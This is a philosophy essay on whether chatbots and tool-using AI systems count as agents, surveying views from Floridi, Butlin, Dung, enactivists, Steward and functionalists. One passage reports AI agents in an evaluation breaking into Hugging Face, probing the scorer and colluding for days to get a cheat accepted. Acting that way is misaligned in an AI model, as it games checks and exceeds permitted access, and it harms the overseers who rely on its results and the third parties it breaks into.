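Wong's own doubts about ChatGPT were based partly on its behaviour. In one set of Turing tests he cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. Despite this near success, he noted that it had difficulty with ConceptARC, a simplified relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). François Chollet designed ARC in 2019 as a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Wong thought that this kind of abstraction and reasoning would be a sign of mental agency.

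That part of the doubt is out of date, because later models have done much better even on the original puzzles, which are harder. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a set of them, and 87.5 per cent when it used far more computing power.

Wong also questions what the scores show. A person solves such a puzzle by actively trying out rules and rejecting the ones that don't fit. A model might reach the same answer without doing anything of the kind. A higher score can't rule this out, so we still have to look at how the system works or how it came to work that way.

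### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed structural criteria for agency that do not require a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which is mainly about accountability, they count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

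The tool-using system is interactive, since it sends commands and receives replies. It also carries out many steps after a single request, which gives it some autonomy. The chatbot is interactive too, but it does nothing between messages. Whether either system is adaptable depends on what we look at. The numbers inside the network stay fixed during a conversation, but an instruction at the start changes how the system responds to everything that follows. Floridi and Sanders accept this relativity, holding that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which we describe it.

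Floridi later described language models as a case of agency without intelligence, because they succeed at tasks without understanding anything. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that ChatGPT does not produce meaningful text by itself. A person has to choose a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections. If we call producing the text an action, its agent is the person and the model together, and the person is intelligent. This is a fair description of someone writing an essay with a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a tool-using system that works for hours while its user is asleep.

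Van Lier also complains that Floridi and Sanders describe agents so broadly that both a man and an earthquake qualify, since each starts a change in its surroundings. "Agent" then means little more than "cause". Their three narrower criteria don't include having goals either, so a system could meet all of them without trying to achieve anything.

### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske thought that what makes behaviour an action is how the system learned it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Dretske's theory has three conditions:

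1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when there is a red pellet in view.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation. Pecking in that state gets the bird food because the state usually means that a pellet is there.

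When these conditions hold, Dretske says, the bird pecks because it "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it. A thermostat does not qualify, because its designers built in the connection between temperature and heating.

Butlin finds Dretske's conditions too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which the program produces an output, receives the correct answer and adjusts itself to come closer next time. After training, some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and that correlation is why the pattern leads to the label "panda". So AlexNet meets the conditions, but it isn't pursuing any goal. It performs a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

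Reinforcement learning is different in two ways. The program receives a score rather than the correct answer, and its outputs affect which inputs it gets next. It therefore has to learn to do things that bring no immediate reward but lead to a better position. In a common method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it does a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

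R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best option in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a program in a maze estimates that turning left is worth 4 points. It turns left and gets no points, but reaches a junction where the best option has an estimated value of 10 points. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the program raises its estimate for turning left. Over many attempts, these updates also raise the estimates for earlier steps that led to a reward.

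Butlin concludes that an agent is something that has learned to produce outputs because of their effects over a whole series of interactions. Systems trained by reinforcement learning generally meet this condition, and systems trained only by supervised learning do not. A system remains an agent even if engineers stop its learning after training, because its outputs still result from that kind of learning.

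Butlin denied that foundation models were agents, because their predictions in training have no effect on the next piece of text they receive. But developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. Suppose they let the tool-using system send commands to a practice database, show it the replies and reward it if the right booking is gone from the database at the end. The system then meets Butlin's condition, because it learns to look up a booking number as a way to cancel the booking later.

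It is less clear whether the chatbot is an agent. If people rate each reply separately, the training resembles choosing between slot machines, where one choice doesn't change the options available for the next. Butlin says systems built for such problems are not generally agents. But each token of a reply becomes part of the input for the next token. If we treat each token as an output, a single reply is a series of interactions, and the rating is a reward for the whole series.

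Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second system to copy the outputs of an agent until the two respond identically. Surprisingly, Butlin's view implies that the copy would not be an agent. Butlin accepts this, because only the original system's own learning was sensitive to what its outputs led to. The case is fairly realistic, since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. It seems reasonable to refer to a system's history to explain why it sends commands to hotels, but it is strange that two systems with the same structure and behaviour could differ in whether they are trying to cancel a booking now.

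### Looking ahead

Some programs also work out the consequences of their options before choosing. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes one that keeps a table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. It calculates where every sequence of actions would lead, up to a fixed number of steps, and begins the best one. Butlin argues that we may reasonably say such programs act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose the action on that basis. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise identifies agency with the ability to model the results of different possible actions, and explicitly includes artificial systems.

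Dung thinks acting for reasons takes more than this. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain calculates the outcomes of possible movements, but those calculations are not her reasons, since she can't reflect on them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons and accept or reject them. The tool-using system might write, "The booking number must be wrong, so I should check it before trying again." This looks like reflection, and the sentence affects what the system does next because it becomes part of the input. But the system learned from a great deal of text in which people reflect on their reasons, so we would expect it to write such sentences whether or not it was reflecting.

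Researchers have begun to look for planning inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. So the model had chosen the last word in advance and then chosen the earlier words to lead up to it.

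This is better evidence than a written plan, because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed with it. But Butlin had already considered that a foundation model might select a word by looking at which words could follow it, and said this would not be agency if the model did it only to predict the next word more accurately. Someone predicting the next word of a poem also has to think about what could come later in the line. The experiment therefore shows that the model looks ahead, but not that it prefers any particular outcome.

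We could also ask how hard a model works towards a goal that someone gives it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues used simple subtasks to estimate a model's capabilities, then checked how fully it used them on a larger task. Models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic differed in goal-directedness, but each was fairly consistent across tasks. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and encouraging them in the prompt had only a moderate effect. The consistency suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable characteristic of a model, distinct from its skill. However, the researchers supplied the goals, and the models were those of early 2025.

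Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly divide the question of whether ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask first whether a language model has internal representations, and then whether it has dispositions to act. The rhyming experiment is mainly evidence about representations, while Everitt's measurements are more about dispositions.

### Five dimensions

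Dung doubts that a single test can settle whether a system is an agent. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can score high on some and low on others. The table applies these dimensions to the two systems, assuming that the tool-using system was trained with a practice database in the way described above.

| Dimension | What it covers | Chatbot | Tool-using system |
|---|---|---|---|
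| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states | At least minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Waits for a message | Usually waits for a request, then continues alone |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without another's help | None, since a person has to act on the text | Some, over digital records |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to what steps lead to; long-term plans | Limited, especially if it keeps nothing between conversations | Higher |
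| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | Uncertain | Uncertain |

This lets us say how the two systems differ without first deciding whether either is "really" an agent. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for agency and uses Dennett's undemanding notion of a goal, so on his view both systems are agents of a limited kind.

Efficacy is an odd dimension of agency to include if we are interested in a system's goals. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, but their intentions may be as clear as anyone's.

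### Whose goals are they?

A sceptic can accept that these systems have goals in Dennett's sense and still deny that the goals are their own. The traveller decided to cancel the booking, and engineers decided that the system should carry out her requests. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within "pre-programmed objectives".

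This objection needs more than the fact that a system's goals came from somewhere else, because the same is true of people. A hotel clerk cancels bookings because guests ask her to and her employer pays her, and she did not choose to be a creature that gets hungry. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, accept that every autonomous system begins with goals given to it by a programmer or by nature. They require that some things be "up to" the system, as it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They also require that what an agent does depend on what it has learned and experienced as an individual, and that it be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it was given. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds.

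By this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. One of their examples is Coscientist, a system that was asked to carry out a chemical reaction, searched the web for suitable conditions and ran the experiment in a real laboratory. It worked largely without human help, but people had determined both the task and the tools, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard it as more like a tool than an agent. The tool-using system in the hotel example is similar. It may decide whether to look up the booking number first, but it hardly decides whether to cancel the booking.

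While carrying out tasks, more recent systems have formed goals that nobody gave them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to the Redwood researcher's summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

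Understanding the scorer looks like a new goal in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense, because the agents formed it while pursuing something else. The sceptic can reply that it came directly from the goal of getting a high score, which people set. But a student who breaks into an office to find out how the examiners mark papers also does it to get a high mark, and we attribute that plan to the student, not to the people who created the marking system.

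In a further experiment based on Ward and colleagues' definition, researchers could guarantee the agents a high score and see whether the agents still investigated the scorer. If they stopped, they had investigated it only as a means to a high score, but if they continued, they had become interested in investigating it for its own sake, or at least kept doing so out of habit.

We should be cautious about inferring agents' aims from what they write. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Still, the conclusion about the scorer fits what the agents did over several days, so it doesn't depend entirely on what they said about themselves.

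### Playing a character

Another sceptical reply is that a language model only plays a character who has goals. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it until the player gives up, then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" both times, but the chatbot had not thought of anything and was playing the part of someone who had.

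A chatbot that says it has a goal may not have one. Developers train it to respond as a helpful assistant would, so it will say that it wants to help. If told to, it will also speak as a villain who wants to do harm. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), a position paper, warns that people tend to treat anything that acts like an agent as one, although a language model may only be mimicking human behaviour.

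The twenty-questions result depends on how the system works. A system that wrote "teapot" in its private notes before the first question, and consulted them, would name the same object each time we regenerated its answer. In a limited sense, it would have had the teapot in mind. The same applies to a tool-using system that writes down its task, such as cancelling a booking, and checks its progress against that note. If we regenerate its last step, the details may change, but it will probably still be trying to cancel the booking.

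An actor can also do real things while playing a part. If he plays a thief and takes a spectator's watch, he has really taken it. We say he only pretends to want the watch because other desires, such as wanting to keep his job, explain his behaviour. To say that a language model only pretends to want to cancel the booking, we would need to identify something it wants instead. One suggestion is that it wants to play the character well, but that is itself a goal. If it wants nothing, it is not like an actor, and the sceptic has to argue directly that the character's goals are not real.

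### Which thing would be the agent?

If there are goals here, it is not obvious what has them. One candidate is the model, but the same model may be helping two competing travellers book the last room in a hotel. If both goals belonged to the model, it would be working against itself. The model also does nothing when it is stored on a disk and not running. Butlin says that when he calls artificial systems agents, he means particular implementations, not the algorithms they implement.

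Another candidate is one running conversation, including the text so far and any tools connected to it. This seems the best choice for the tool-using system. The conversation contains the traveller's request, a record of what has failed and the hotel's latest reply, and we use these to predict the next step. The drawback is that such an agent may exist for only a few minutes.

The character is distinct from both the conversation and the model, because a user can ask for several characters in one conversation, and developers can replace the model while keeping the character. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss Smallville, a simulated town in which ChatGPT controls many inhabitants. Each inhabitant starts with a short description of its occupation and relationships, then accumulates its own memories and plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that these inhabitants could count as genuine agents within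 the simulation. Smallville's creators disagreed, and compared the inhabitants to animated Disney characters, which are believable without having agency.

Memory makes these candidates harder to separate. If developers let the tool-using system keep notes about the traveller, next week's conversation can continue this week's plan, and it becomes reasonable to treat the two conversations as one longer-lived agent. In the Hugging Face incident, the investigators counted about 1,200 agents because about 1,200 copies were running in separate test environments. But the copies shared what they learned on a message board and worked on the same plan, so some of the goals may have belonged to the group.

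## Must an agent be a living thing?

We had to choose between the model, the conversation and the character because nothing in the software settles where an agent would begin and end. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists consider this alone a reason to doubt that software is an agent. A bacterium, by contrast, builds the membrane that separates it from the water around it, so its boundary doesn't depend on our choice. According to the enactive approach, minds arise from the way living things keep themselves alive by interacting with their surroundings, and agency starts with something like the bacterium.

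### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They expect this description to be uncontroversial, and they derive three conditions for agency from it.

The first requirement is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. We can call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our purposes group them together. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some things must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, since people could mark off an artificial agent without starting a regress.

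The second condition, "interactional asymmetry", is that the agent must be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. We can't simply look for whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is doing something although the wind carries it. Nor can we rely on statistical measures of influence, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

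dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The third applies only during some interval T, when the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver starts on solid ground, and a few muscle movements put her into free fall. After that, gravity determines nearly all of her motion, but unlike the person who slipped, she brought about the change in conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building the model often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

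The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent must be able to succeed or fail by standards of its own. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any goal of hers, so they are not actions. The table gives the verdicts on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
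|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The chemical reactions inside a bacterium produce its membrane and many of the molecules that those same reactions need. Without a supply of matter and energy, the network of reactions runs down. The bacterium therefore has a boundary, and some things are good or bad for it without a designer having to decide which. For example, sugar keeps the reactions going, while a poison may break down the membrane.

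The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments attached to its surface. They drive it forward when they turn one way, and when they reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often if the concentration of sugar has been rising, so over time it drifts towards the source. It registers only whether the concentration is going up or down, and has no map of the gradient or of its own position. The sugar it reaches feeds the reactions that maintain its membrane and flagella, so the bacterium helps to maintain itself by swimming.

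A thermostat also corrects departures from a set state, but it normally continues to exist whatever the room's temperature. The people who set the temperature are the ones who mind if it is wrong.

*Defining Agency* treats life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this definition as requiring metabolism. The definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would tend to run down in isolation. The system must also change its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The processes could be chemical reactions, but also patterns of brain activity or social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of organisation from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. So on the enactive view, an agent must be organised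 the way living things are, whether or not it is alive.

### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail that of interactional asymmetry.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not meet the condition of individuality, because people build, power and repair them, and nothing in the models' output helps to produce them. They also find it hard to say what the system would be. It might be the text as it passes through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing.

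On normativity, a model is not at risk if it does badly. A bacterium has to keep working to stay in existence, while a stored model lasts as long as the disk does without doing anything. Errors do affect a model during training, when engineers adjust its internal numbers in response. But the engineers also choose the measure of error that training reduces, and *Defining Agency* rules out systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside.

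Language models only partly meet the requirement of interactional asymmetry. A bare language model does nothing until it receives text. But its output feeds back into its input, so a plan it writes early affects what it does later. Tools and stored notes add to this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to something rolling downhill that can partly reshape the slope as it goes.

In place of "agent", they propose "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out complicated operations without human help but doesn't set its own norms. The system is an interlocutor in two senses, because it can keep up its side of a conversation and because it stands between its users and an enormous body of human writing. They reserve "action" for what agents do and "operation" for what machines do, and they call something a "task" if it can be either. Cancelling a booking is a task because it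 is an action when a clerk does it and an operation when the tool-using system does. This distinction explains why we use the same verb for both, but it assumes that the system is not an agent, so it can't be evidence for that conclusion.

Some of what Barandiaran and Almendros wrote about performance is out of date. They described language models as very limited at complex planning, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on a shared plan for days. They also described the models as far behind people on tests of agent-like work, and cited ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles, as easy for people and hard for language models. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard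 conditions.

They also said that a model doesn't realise it has made a mistake unless someone asks, and took this as a sign that it lacks norms. That evidence is now weaker. In Anthropic's security tests, one model stopped when it found that its supposedly simulated target was real. This doesn't affect the main argument, because a system could get every answer right without having produced itself or having anything to lose by getting one wrong.

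### Steward on self-moving animals

Helen Steward also ties agency to life, but for a different reason. She holds that only creatures of biological origin move themselves. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. To act, in her view, is to settle something that was still open, such as whether and when to move a leg. If earlier events had already settled it, the animal would not be the one settling it. Since some animals do move themselves, she concludes that determinism is false. Steward and Law explain in *Free Will* that her view implies that many animals, not only humans, make genuine choices and could have done otherwise.

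Software might not qualify as an agent. If engineers run a program twice from the same starting state, with the same input and the same sequence of "random" numbers, it should give the same output, so the program has nothing left to decide. They could use a physically random source instead, but then chance, not the program, would determine the output.

But someone could say the same about an animal. The events in its brain may all be determined, or some may be random, and in either case it isn't obvious what the animal itself contributes. Steward answers that the way organisms are organised lets the whole animal settle things that its parts do not. We then need to know why only a biological organisation could do this.

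"Biological origin" also seems to be the wrong requirement if organisation is what matters. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a natural bacterium from bottled ingredients. Steward's condition, taken literally, would exclude it. Barandiaran and colleagues would count it as an agent, since they require only the right organisation.

### The octopus's arm

The usual criteria for artificial agents may be too weak even when applied to living tissue. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca tests Floridi and Sanders's three criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) on the arm of an octopus.

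The agent is the octopus rather than its arm, even though the arm interacts with its surroundings, operates without constant direction and adjusts what it does. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm can keep its reflexes and its ability to move for up to three hours. To bring food to the mouth, an attached arm has to bend at the right places. This is hard for a limb with no bones, but the nerves in the arm control it without the brain. The suckers detect chemicals as well as touch, and the arm appears to store patterns of movement acquired through experience.

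Figà-Talamanca says an octopus's arm lacks "functional unity". An agent must both generate its own goals and pursue them, but the arm only pursues the octopus's goals. The octopus's brain may generate goals, but it can't pursue them without a body, so it isn't an agent either. He puts AI systems in the same category as the arm. The software in a self-driving car works out a route, but the person in the car has decided where to go.

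He also argues from how we interpret behaviour. Suppose a severed arm picked up some food and bent just as it would if it were attached. Because the arm has no mouth to bring the food to, we couldn't say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. Similarly, he thinks, we can describe an AI system's behaviour as purposeful only by referring to its users. One objection is that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of the voyage. He answers that when we look at the sailor alone, we can at least see that she is doing something intentional, whereas we can't see this when we look at a compass alone.

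Some AI systems are more like the sailor than he allows. The agents at Hugging Face were finding out how the scorer worked, although nobody had asked them to, and referring to what the people running the evaluation wanted would not help us describe this. So the argument has to rest on functional unity, and in particular on the claim that AI systems don't generate their own goals. The argument doesn't establish that claim, and the same incident gives some reason to question it.

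Floridi and Sanders could also accept that the arm is an agent at some level of description. Figà-Talamanca would reply that "agent" then no longer has its usual meaning. He prefers to call AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds", by which he means parts of the environment that people use to get things done, but that respond with some independence. It can be hard to say who performed the resulting action.

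### Robots and machines that maintain themselves

On these arguments, the ability to move does not make something an agent, since an octopus's arm moves well without being one. A language model connected to mechanical arms would still fail the enactive conditions, because people would still build it, repair it and choose its goals. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people usually call robots agents because their parts move as a unit or because they do what their designers find useful, and neither reason is enough. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) assesses fundamental objections that other defenders of a biological concept of agency have made to counting embodied robots as agents.

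An artificial system that maintained itself might count as an agent even without limbs. Barandiaran and Almendros explicitly allow for new, digital forms of agency. Figà-Talamanca discusses a self-driving car that takes itself to a charging station when its battery is low. He denies that its software is preserving itself, because it keeps itself running only by preserving the car. This argument is unconvincing because an animal also keeps its brain alive by feeding the rest of its body. A better objection is that the car does not make or repair its own parts, and that its software would remain intact if the car stood in a garage for a year.

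A harder case would be a booking system that used its earnings to rent its own servers, replaced copies of itself that failed, and would shut down if it stopped earning. It would depend on factories and power stations that it didn't run, but animals depend on plants for oxygen, and the enactive definition allows this kind of dependence. Whether the system met the definition would depend mainly on whether its processes sustained one another or people still did most of the sustaining. If it met the definition, it would have something to lose by being switched off. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that current models' lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature rather than a defect, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt.

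### The functionalist reply

Functionalists say that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does. A belief that it will rain is a state that typically results from evidence of rain and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the state is realized in neurons or transistors. Agents on Earth happen to get their energy through metabolism, but agency doesn't require it.

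Barandiaran and Almendros concede that functionalists have good grounds for treating language models as agents, because these systems can infer that rain calls for an umbrella. It doesn't matter that a model has only read about the weather, since people also get their forecasts by reading. Dung applies Dennett's test to bacteria and chess programs and finds that both have goals in a minimal sense.

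Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this makes agency too easy to achieve. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not, so not everything that comes out of a system is something it does. But a functionalist can draw this distinction without mentioning self-maintenance, since a person guides her hand when she reaches for a bicycle and doesn't guide the wind that blows her towards it.

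A more serious objection is that nothing matters to the software. If the wrong booking disappears, the traveller loses her room and the clerk may lose his job, but the system loses nothing. This is a real difference between a clerk and current software, but a functionalist can reply that something can have a goal without having a stake in achieving it, just as a retired chess player with no reputation to protect still tries to win.

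Wong's warning against treating a feature of familiar agents as a requirement for all agents may apply to the enactive view too, since all the uncontroversial examples of agents are alive. In *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie similarly warns that philosophers' tendency to take human intentional action as their model makes simpler kinds of agency difficult to explain. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid that mistake by starting with bacteria, but relying on bacteria as a model could mislead them in the same way. They do describe their definition as a proposal that is open to revision and need not fit every legitimate use of the word.

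Groups are a partial counterexample. A company is not an organism, but it recruits people to replace those who leave, and it earns the money that pays them. It can therefore fail by a standard set by what it needs to keep going. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept a company as an agent, since they allow networks of social habits. Group agents would show that an agent need not be an organism, but because a company has living members, they would leave open whether there could be agents without any living things.

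### Goals that don't serve survival

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on a goal of his own, even though pursuing it kills him. So a goal can be an agent's own without serving the agent's survival.

Enactivists can explain some goals that don't serve survival, because they don't think that all norms come from metabolism. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, people also maintain an identity made up of a network of habits, interests and plans. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paragraph is preserving herself as a philosopher, even if the work does nothing for her health. Similarly, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is perhaps acting as the loyal friend he has become. But the grenade destroys that identity too, so we can say at most that his goal came from something he had maintained until then.

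This helps to explain the soldier, but it also makes software harder to exclude. If the tool-using system keeps notes about how it deals with travellers, consults them in each new case, and rewrites them afterwards, its past behaviour shapes its later behaviour, a little as habits do. Human habits weaken without practice, whereas the notes stay on the disk without the system having to act to preserve them. Barandiaran and Almendros could object on these grounds, but it is unclear why a goal should be less the system's own because the record of it lasts.

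A goal can serve a system's survival without being the system's own. If engineers rewarded a program for staying switched on, it would try to stay on, but only because they had chosen that goal for it. An enactivist would say that a bacterium is different because its need for sugar follows from how it is organised now, not from anyone's choice.

Formosa and colleagues also object to goals that others have chosen. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. This comparison is a reason to deny the systems full autonomy, as Formosa and colleagues do, but not to deny them agency, because a person brought up to obey still acts when she carries out an order.

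### What would decide the question

There is a similar dispute about which systems are cognitive. According to *Cognition spaces* (2026), those who draw a sharp line around cognitive systems worry that looser definitions would include anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. Researchers in the new field of diverse intelligence treat the question as an experimental one.

An experiment on agency could compare two artificial systems with the same training and the same task, only one of which had to maintain itself. If only that one formed new goals in unfamiliar circumstances, or gave up a failing plan without being told, self-maintenance would explain something important about agency, and functionalists would have to take it seriously. If the two did equally well, self-maintenance would look more like part of how agency evolved than a condition for having it. Barandiaran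 and colleagues say that their definition should be tested against results from models, so they could not ignore this outcome.

A second kind of test would assess a system's organisation instead of its performance. They say that with an ideal definition, we could take a physical system or a simulation with unlabelled variables and identify, almost automatically, its boundary, its norms and whether it was acting. They don't claim to have reached such a definition. With one, we could find out whether the booking system with its own servers maintained itself in the required sense.

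Even that would not tell us whether self-maintenance is what makes something an agent. To find out, we need cases in which someone has a goal but does not maintain himself, such as that of the soldier. If his goal is his own because it guides what he does and fits with the rest of what he wants, software could in principle have goals in the same way without being anything like a living thing. But if it is his own only because he has had to maintain himself, current software has no goals of its own. The functionalist explains more simply why the soldier counts as acting, since that explanation refers only to what moved him at the time, but the enactivist better explains why the act was a sacrifice for him.

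## Does a chatbot assert, promise or apologise?

Speaking seems to be the only thing a chatbot does without anyone's help. It can't cancel a booking, but it can apparently tell someone when a library closes, promise to be more careful and apologise for a mistake. Philosophers call the things people do by saying something "speech acts". If a chatbot performs speech acts, it acts, even though it has no body and isn't alive.

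### Four levels of speaking

J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) distinguishes several things a speaker does with a single sentence. Suppose a librarian tells a visitor, "The library closes at nine."

A librarian who tells a visitor "The library closes at nine" utters English words in a grammatical order, which Austin called the phatic act. She could do this without knowing what the words meant. She also says something with a meaning, and this is the locutionary act. An actor who speaks the line on stage does the same without telling anyone about a real library. The librarian, however, informs the visitor of the closing time. This is the illocutionary act, and it depends on more than the words, since the same sentence may be a warning to a student who starts a long chapter at ten to nine. Finally, she may get the visitor to hurry by saying it, which is the perlocutionary act.

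If a chatbot produces the sentence, the visitor may hurry just as much. The experiment in which people gave more to charity after talking to a model leaves little doubt that a chatbot's text can change what people do. But a clock that runs fast can also make someone hurry, so the effect doesn't show that the chatbot told her anything.

Some writers assume that a chatbot can make assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's terms to a model that produces "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. It treats the sentence as an assertion and criticises the model for claiming knowledge it doesn't have. This criticism is fair only if the model can make assertions. If it can't, the sentence may still be false, but nobody has broken a rule about when to assert things.

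### Words without a speaker

Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, which require a speaker to use words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can perform one by uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", as long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Because language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

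Green offers this argument as a simpler alternative to Steffen Koch's. Koch relies on the causal theory of reference, which says that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, if later speakers passed it on in the right way. On this theory, a chatbot's "Obama" refers to Obama because the model picked up the name from people who used it for him. But speakers are supposed to intend to use a name as those before them did, which makes the theory difficult to apply to chatbots. Koch suggests it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. Green finds this too weak. If a woman told us she'd had no intention of referring to anyone when she said "Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him. Koch's argument also covers only names and words for kinds of things, while Green's also covers words like "every" and "must".

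Some philosophers would deny that a system without intentions can produce words. David Kaplan held that a speaker's intention determines which word she has uttered. If she mentions a "racket" in the closet, for example, her intention determines whether she has used the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that words have a public meaning even when it doesn't match what the speaker had in mind. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then carries out a medical test at four, it would be strange to say that the message meant nothing. The example gives their reply less support than it seems to, because the doctor did intend to write English words and only sent them to the wrong person.

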